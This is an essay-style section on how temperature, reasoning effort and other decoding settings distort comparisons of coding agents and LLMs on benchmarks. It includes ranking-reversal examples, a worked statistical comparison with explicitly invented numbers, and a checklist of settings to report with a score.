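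Evaluators can also report a temperature that the provider would not have applied. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, lists a temperature of 1.0 for the Gemini and GPT models and 0.6 for the rest, and describes these as the providers' recommendations. The models at 0.6 include Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic applied a custom temperature to those models only when extended thinking was off, so the listed temperature, the listed thinking setting or both must be wrong. *SWE-Doctor* lists temperature 0 and high effort for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are compatible only if the model ran without extended thinking.

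### No value at all

In *SWE-bench Verified*, Vals AI (2026) tested 88 combinations of model and scaffold, using each provider's default configuration except for the output cap, which it set as high as possible. The company says it aims for a framework that is fair to all models, even if a specially built scaffold would suit some of them better. It retired the benchmark in September because scores had become too high to separate models.

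When evaluators send no temperature, providers can't reject the setting and gateways can't silently drop it, so the evaluators' records match what the provider received. The scores also reflect what customers get with the default settings.

The drawback of using defaults is that providers choose them, perhaps for cost and speed as well as quality, and can change them. For an open-weight model, the hosting company or the server software sets the default, so the same model can run at different temperatures on two services.

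Default reasoning levels also differ, and they may matter more than default temperatures. OpenAI's default reasoning effort for GPT-5.2 is "none". If Vals AI followed its rule for that model, GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% without reasoning and is listed in the same table as models that reason by default. Another entry is named "GPT 5.4 (xhigh)", which suggests that Vals AI made an exception for that model.

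At the top of the table, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4%, a difference of three tasks. The company does not give the number of runs in its description of its method. If each score comes from one run, the standard deviation of the difference due to run noise could be as high as 1.1 points. A rerun could easily reverse the order, and so could a small effect of the default settings.

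### How the policy can reverse a ranking

In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of SWE-bench Verified at temperature 0 and 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0, both with the nano-agent scaffold. Suppose a leaderboard with this scaffold also includes a locked model whose true score, averaged over many runs, is 26%:

| Policy | DeepSWE-preview | Locked model | Leader |
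|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 where accepted | 20.4% | 26% | Locked model by 5.6 points |
| Recommended value | 31.4% | 26% | DeepSWE-preview by 5.4 points |

More runs would not reveal the problem. DeepSWE-preview's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 points at both temperatures. If the locked model's standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Each lead in the table is about three times as large, so one run per model would produce the same leader about 999 times out of 1,000. In the actual experiment, the lowest of DeepSWE-preview's ten runs at temperature 1.0 was 28.8%, still above 26%. Two leaderboards could therefore publish opposite rankings that are both highly repeatable.

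Both rankings are correct for the settings used. DeepSWE-preview is the weaker agent at temperature 0, but a developer choosing between the two would have no reason to run it at 0, so the ranking at the recommended temperature is more useful to them.

The outcome under the other two policies is uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues did not test DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0.7. Linear interpolation between its two measured scores gives 28.1%, which would put it ahead of the locked model, but the drop may not be linear. If the evaluator sends no temperature, the result depends on the hosting service's default.

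Switching between two policies reverses a ranking when the locked model's score lies between the other model's two scores. For DeepSWE-preview, those two scores are 11 points apart in nano-agent and 15.2 points apart in R2E-Gym, the other scaffold in the experiment. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, they are only 0.3 points apart, at 63.5% and 63.8%. A locked model at 60% or 67% would rank the same against Devstral-2 under either policy, so temperature 0 does no harm here. An evaluator who had tried temperature 0 only on Devstral-2 might wrongly conclude that it was safe for every model.

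### Choosing settings after seeing the scores

An evaluator can fix the rule for any of the four policies before running anything. Choosing settings separately for each model makes it easier to favour a result, even unintentionally.

*SWE-Replay* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to make repeated attempts at software issues, used a temperature of 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and Devstral-Small-2. The paper says these values were chosen from experience "to achieve the best performance", although Google advises keeping Gemini 3 Pro at 1.0. Each model ran at only one temperature, so the effect of temperature can't be separated from the differences between the models, even though the paper says the different values show how the method performs at different temperatures.

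Researchers can also choose which model to report after seeing the scores. Son and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with identical settings and, as they disclose in a footnote, published the results for GPT-5 because it did best. Judging by GPT-5's pass rates on SOOHAK-Mini, the easier part of the collection, the best of three equally good models would still score about half a point above its true average there. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the same problems is also about half a point.

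*Evaluation is All You Need* makes the broader argument that evaluation conditions alone can produce gains as large as those from further training. Its evidence does not concern temperature, which Sun, Lin and colleagues left at the recommended values because earlier work had already covered it. They varied other conditions, mainly on four reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Most scores were averages of 64 runs:

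| Condition | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Order of the answer options and position of the correct one | Mostly more than 5 points |
| Version of the mathematics problems, which differ in how they describe figures | Up to 3.9 points |
| Instruction before or after the question | Less than 2 points |
| Model on one GPU or split across two | Less than 2 points |

The changes below 2 points could be noise. On the 2024 mathematics problems, single runs of the smallest model ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of 64 runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Sun, Lin and colleagues judged each change against only one repeat of the whole experiment, which is too few to measure the noise well. The effect of the answer options is much better established because it is larger and GPQA Diamond has more questions.

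That effect alone can create an apparent improvement. With the correct answer always listed first, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's published score is 49.1%. A team could train this model further without improving it, test it with the correct answer first, and report a gain of 5.6 points over the published score. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "strategic overclaiming", but the experiments show only that such gains are possible, not that any team produced them on purpose.

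Temperature can also produce a false gain with coding agents. If a team ran DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 and compared the result with the same model's score at 0, it would find a gain of 11 points without having improved the model. Sun, Lin and colleagues recommend rerunning the older model under the same conditions instead of quoting its published score, which would remove this error.

### What published scores leave out

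The table lists the settings that several leaderboards and papers report. A dash marks a setting not specified in the published rules or method description.

| Source | Temperature | Truncation rule | Reasoning level | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, release 1.x | 0 where supported | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench, release 2.x | None sent | – | – | – |
| SWE-rebench | Recommended | Recommended | – | 5 |
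| Vals AI | Default | Default | Default | – |
| Epoch AI | – | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Default, or 0.4 for one model | Default | Medium | 1 |
| Son and colleagues | 1.0 or 0.6 | Default | Listed by model | 3 |
| JafariRaviz and colleagues | 0.7 where accepted | Top-p 0.95 where accepted | Listed by model | 40–100 |

The papers disclose more than most of the leaderboards, but even a detailed description can omit the decoding settings. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI documents its prompt, tools, token limits and software versions, and estimates that leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. The description doesn't give the temperature or the number of runs, although changing the temperature can move a score by more than 10 points.

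"Default" and "recommended" are also incomplete descriptions unless the source gives the actual values and the date, because defaults may change before someone repeats the evaluation. For an open-weight model, the reader also needs to know which company hosted it or which server software the evaluator used.

Given the results of Roush and colleagues, leaving out the truncation rule matters little if the source states a temperature of 1 or below. If the source also leaves out the temperature, readers cannot tell whether the truncation rule mattered.

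## Which comparisons remain valid when decoding cannot be matched

Evaluators can still compare a temperature-locked model fairly with an adjustable one, but the lock limits which questions the comparison can answer. "Equal footing" can mean at least four different things:

| Equal footing means | What the evaluator equalises | Possible with a locked model? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal values | The temperature and truncation rule | Only at the provider's own values, if it documents them |
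| Equal randomness | How widely each model spreads probability over possible next tokens | No, unless the provider reveals the probabilities |
| As served | Nothing: each model runs as its provider or developer intends | Yes |
| Equal cost | Money or tokens spent per task | Approximately, by adjusting effort or the number of attempts |

### What a locked model allows

If a provider documents a fixed temperature of 1, an evaluator can set every adjustable model to 1 as well, but cannot compare the models at any other shared temperature. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) used 1.0 for all four of its models because, according to the paper, two of them ran at a fixed provider default. The nominal temperatures then match, but the locked model's truncation rule may still be unknown.

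Equal randomness is harder to establish because measuring it directly requires the models' token probabilities. An evaluator could run both agents 50 times on one task, count how many different first commands each one issues, and adjust the open-weight model's decoding settings until its count matches the other's. But an agent may vary less because it can identify where the bug is, so equal variety in commands does not establish equal randomness in decoding.

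Cost is easier to compare because providers also bill for hidden reasoning tokens. The evaluator can calculate the average cost per task and adjust it by changing the effort level. A model that costs a quarter as much per attempt could also make four attempts for the same price, but this only helps if something, such as a good set of tests, can identify a successful attempt.

One service may fix a model's decoding settings while another lets users change them, even if the model's weights are public. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature for the company's reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 rejected requests with a temperature of 0.

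### Why equal temperatures can give unequal randomness

Training can sharpen a model's probabilities, which leaves temperature less to work with. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, B:

B = exp(H̄)

Here H̄ is the average entropy per token, and the entropy of a single step is −Σ p_i ln p_i. B is roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each step. It is 1 if the next token is always certain and 2 if two tokens are always equally likely.

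For a single step at temperature 1, B is 2.3 when the token scores are 2, 1 and 0, and 1.6 when they are 4, 2 and 0.

Real models differ by more than this. Yang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the further training typically reduced B by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, B could fall from 12 to 1.2.

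The same change of settings can affect one model's score much more than another's. On science and engineering questions, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 78.5% and its base model 78.0% at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. At temperature 1 without truncation, they scored 75.9% and 63.5%. Both models used the same settings in each comparison, but the gap between them grew from 0.5 to 12.4 points. The reported uncertainties at the second setting are 3 and 5 points, so the 12.4-point figure is imprecise.

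*Entropy Regularization* (2026) shows how this can exaggerate the benefit of a training method. It compares two versions of a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty for spreading probability widely. With greedy decoding, the penalty raised the score from 49.1% to 58.2%. With sampling at temperature 0.8, the gain was about twice as large, from 38.3% to 57.3%, because sampling lowered the ordinary model's score by 10.9 points and the penalized model's by only 0.9.

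The paper points out that sampling a sharpened model at temperature 0.8 resembles sampling the original at a lower temperature. A comparison at one fixed temperature can't separate that effect from better reasoning. The paper uses greedy decoding for its main results because changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely. Coding agents often can't use greedy decoding, because models with locked decoding settings don't offer it and some reasoning models get stuck in loops with it.

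An agent's randomness also depends on what happens during the task. Yang and colleagues found that B usually falls as a model continues its own text but rises after unexpected feedback from the environment. Two agents matched at the start of a rollout could therefore differ in randomness once their commands return different results.

### Matched settings or settings as served

Matched settings help researchers identify what caused a difference in scores. If two versions of a model run with the same scaffold, prompt and decoding settings, none of those can explain a gap between their scores. Other researchers can also repeat the experiment using the published values. Provider defaults don't guarantee this, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* lists its reliance on them as a limit on reproducibility.

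The main objection to matching temperatures is that the same temperature may suit one model and harm another. For example, greedy decoding hurt DeepSWE-preview far more than Qwen3-32B, so comparing the two at temperature 0 partly measures how much each model's performance drops under a setting its developers never intended.

Running each model as served avoids this penalty and measures what users get. Users can't run a locked model at another temperature, so its score there would have little practical use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, similarly notes that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

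But an as-served score measures the whole service, not just the model. If a locked model wins because its provider uses a better truncation rule, users of the open-weight model could copy the rule and close the gap.

The International Network recommends scoring all models the same way, but says that how far to standardise generation settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The Network formally excludes agents from its guide but says many of the practices apply to them. As-served settings are better for choosing between two services, while matched settings, preferably at more than one temperature, are better for studying a training method on open-weight models.

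Evaluators who tune the temperature of an open-weight model should do so on tasks that are not used for its final score. Otherwise, the model gains an advantage because evaluators report the luckiest of several results. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score.

### Designs that work with a locked model

The most direct comparison is to run each model several times as its provider serves it, on the same tasks and with the same scaffold. Alternating between the models makes it less likely that an outage or a busy period affects only one of them. The evaluator then subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each task and averages the differences. This can establish which service scores higher, but it can't explain the difference.

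Repeated runs do not make a comparison valid if the evaluator treats unequal settings as equal. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times per task at temperature 0, so that any variation would come from sources other than sampling. They left reasoning models at the providers' defaults because those models had no temperature setting, so sampling may account for some of the variation in those models' results. They found that reasoning models were generally more reliable, but the unequal temperatures could have made that gap larger or smaller. They also warn that results at temperature 0 may overestimate agents' reliability at the temperatures where they are most accurate.

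Evaluators can calculate both pass^k and pass@1 from the same rollouts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that failures confined to a fixed set of tasks are easier to mitigate than unpredictable ones.

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) ran agents three times on physics research tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3 each reached the top grade at least once on 40% of tasks, but GPT-5.6-Sol reached it in all three runs on 10% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 4%. Every published share is a multiple of 2%, so there may have been only 50 tasks, which would make those shares five tasks and two. A low pass^k (the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed) also doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the provider's decoding settings.

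To compare models at equal cost, an evaluator can run each one at several effort levels and plot its score against the average cost per task. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks at medium effort for $0.40 each and 66% at high effort for $1.20, while model B solves 63% at high effort for $0.80. A table of high-effort scores would put A 3 points ahead, but a straight line between A's two results gives it the same score as B at $0.80. That line is only a guess about an effort level that the provider may not offer. The curves can show which model gives better results for a given budget, but not which uses less computation, because prices reflect profit margins and discounts.

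A temperature sweep on open-weight models shows how much temperature can change scores on the chosen benchmark and scaffold. If the scores of several varied models move by less than 1 point between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, a 10-point lead for a locked model is unlikely to depend on its temperature. But the locked model's score could move more than theirs, because its training may have made it more sensitive to temperature. Even closely related models can differ in this sensitivity, as DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B did, so an open-weight model from the same company is not a safe substitute for a closed one.

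The range of scores from a sweep also depends on the metric. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests how models reason under different assumptions about missing information. Between temperatures 0 and 1, overall accuracy changed by less than 1 point for four models, but two DeepSeek models lost 9.6 and 16.3 points on a stricter measure of whether models handle a switch of assumptions. A range measured for pass@1 may therefore be wrong for pass^k.

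Leaderboards can also publish separate tables for models with locked and adjustable temperatures. The first table uses the providers' settings, and the second can use matched temperatures. A third table, with every model at its provider's default settings, lets readers compare across the two groups. The evaluator should sort models by whether the service used to run them allows the temperature to be changed.

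*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, does something similar for reasoning. It sends no temperature to any model and reports results both at the providers' defaults and at "matched settings", where three models that don't reason by default are set to medium effort. The other eight models' responses are the same in both, so readers can see how much a ranking depends on those three models' defaults.

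### A complete comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare model L, which is locked, with model W, which has open weights. L's provider does not document its temperature, and W's developer recommends 1.0. The evaluator runs both five times on the same 500 tasks, and then runs W another five times at temperature 0.6. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Model and setting | Tasks solved in each run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
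|---|---|---|---|
| L, as served | 66.4, 68.0, 67.0, 69.2, 67.4 | 67.6 | 1.07 |
| W, temperature 1.0 | 62.6, 64.8, 63.4, 65.2, 64.0 | 64.0 | 1.05 |
| W, temperature 0.6 | 64.6, 67.4, 66.0, 67.2, 65.8 | 66.2 | 1.14 |

With W at its recommended temperature, L leads by 3.6 points. The standard error from run noise is

√((1.07² + 1.05²)/5) = 0.67 points

With five runs per model, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 instead of 1.96. L's lead is therefore 3.6 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 5.1. Run noise alone is unlikely to explain this lead on these tasks.

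To generalize to similar tasks, the evaluator uses the 500 task-level differences in success rate. Suppose their standard deviation is 36 points. The standard error is then 36/√500, or 1.6 points, which gives an interval of 0.4 to 6.8 points. L is still ahead, but the interval barely excludes zero and would probably be wider if many of the tasks came from the same few projects.

The extra runs test how much the result depends on W's temperature. At 0.6, W scores 2.2 points higher, which reduces L's lead to 1.4 points, with an interval of −0.2 to 3.0. The sensitivity band for the lead is therefore 1.4 to 3.6 points, or −0.2 to 5.1 once run noise is included. This band covers only the two temperatures tested, and W might score even higher at another.

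Pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five runs, is 55.4% for L. For W, it is 52.4% at temperature 1.0 and 52.2% at 0.6, so the lower temperature raised W's average score but not the share of tasks it solved every time. L's roughly 3-point lead on pass^5 has a margin of error of about 2.6 points from run noise, assuming the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution.

The strongest conclusion about pass@1 that these results support is:

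> L, as served, solved 3.6 percentage points more of these 500 tasks than W did at its recommended temperature of 1.0 (95% interval 2.1 to 5.1). With W at 0.6, L's lead was 1.4 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.0).

The evaluator can't conclude that L would beat W if both models ran at temperature 0.6, because only the provider can set L's temperature. If switching to 0.6 moved L's score by up to 2.2 points in either direction, the amount it moved W's, L would finish anywhere from 0.8 points behind W to 3.6 points ahead. That range assumes L's score would move no further than W's did, which is a guess.

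More runs would not answer that question. The measured lead can be written as

measured lead = lead at matched settings + effect of unmatched settings + run noise

Adding runs reduces only the run noise. With 50 runs per model instead of five, the margin around the 3.6-point lead would fall from 1.5 to 0.4 points. But if the unmatched settings shift the lead by 2.2 points, they do so in every run, so the typical total error, counting both the shift and the run noise, would fall only from 2.3 to 2.2 points. The result would look much more precise but be almost as far from the lead at matched settings.

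### What to report with a score

Most published results omit the settings needed to interpret such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 benchmark results from 30 organisations. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% had no recorded temperature and 95.6% had no recorded cap on output tokens. None of the agent results had a record of the evaluation plan or its limits.

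In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported a result for the same model and metric. In 52% of them, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold Reuel and colleagues chose. The threshold doesn't account for random variation between runs, so some of those differences may be due to chance, but readers can't tell which ones without the settings.

A report should list separately the parameters the evaluator sent and those the service applied. The provider's documentation may show which were applied, and a test can help if it uses enough requests. *Wrong and More Confident* checked DeepSeek's R1 by sending the same prompt twice at temperature 0. Two different replies would be weak evidence that the service had ignored the setting, because greedy decoding can also produce different text.

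At a minimum, a published agent score should come with the information below, filled in here for the invented comparison:

| Item | Model L | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | L-2026-10-15 | W-120B, release 1.2 |
| Endpoint | Provider's own service | Evaluator's server, with software version and GPU type |
| Parameters sent | No temperature or truncation rule | Temperature 1.0 or 0.6, no truncation |
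| Parameters honoured | None sent; provider's values unknown | All, according to the server log |
| Reasoning effort | High, set explicitly | No effort setting; reasoning on |
| Token caps | 64,000 per response | 64,000 per response |
| Scaffold version | 2.1, with the code commit | 2.1, with the code commit |
| Number of runs | 5 | 5 at each temperature |
| Dates | 2–9 November 2026 | 2–9 November 2026 |
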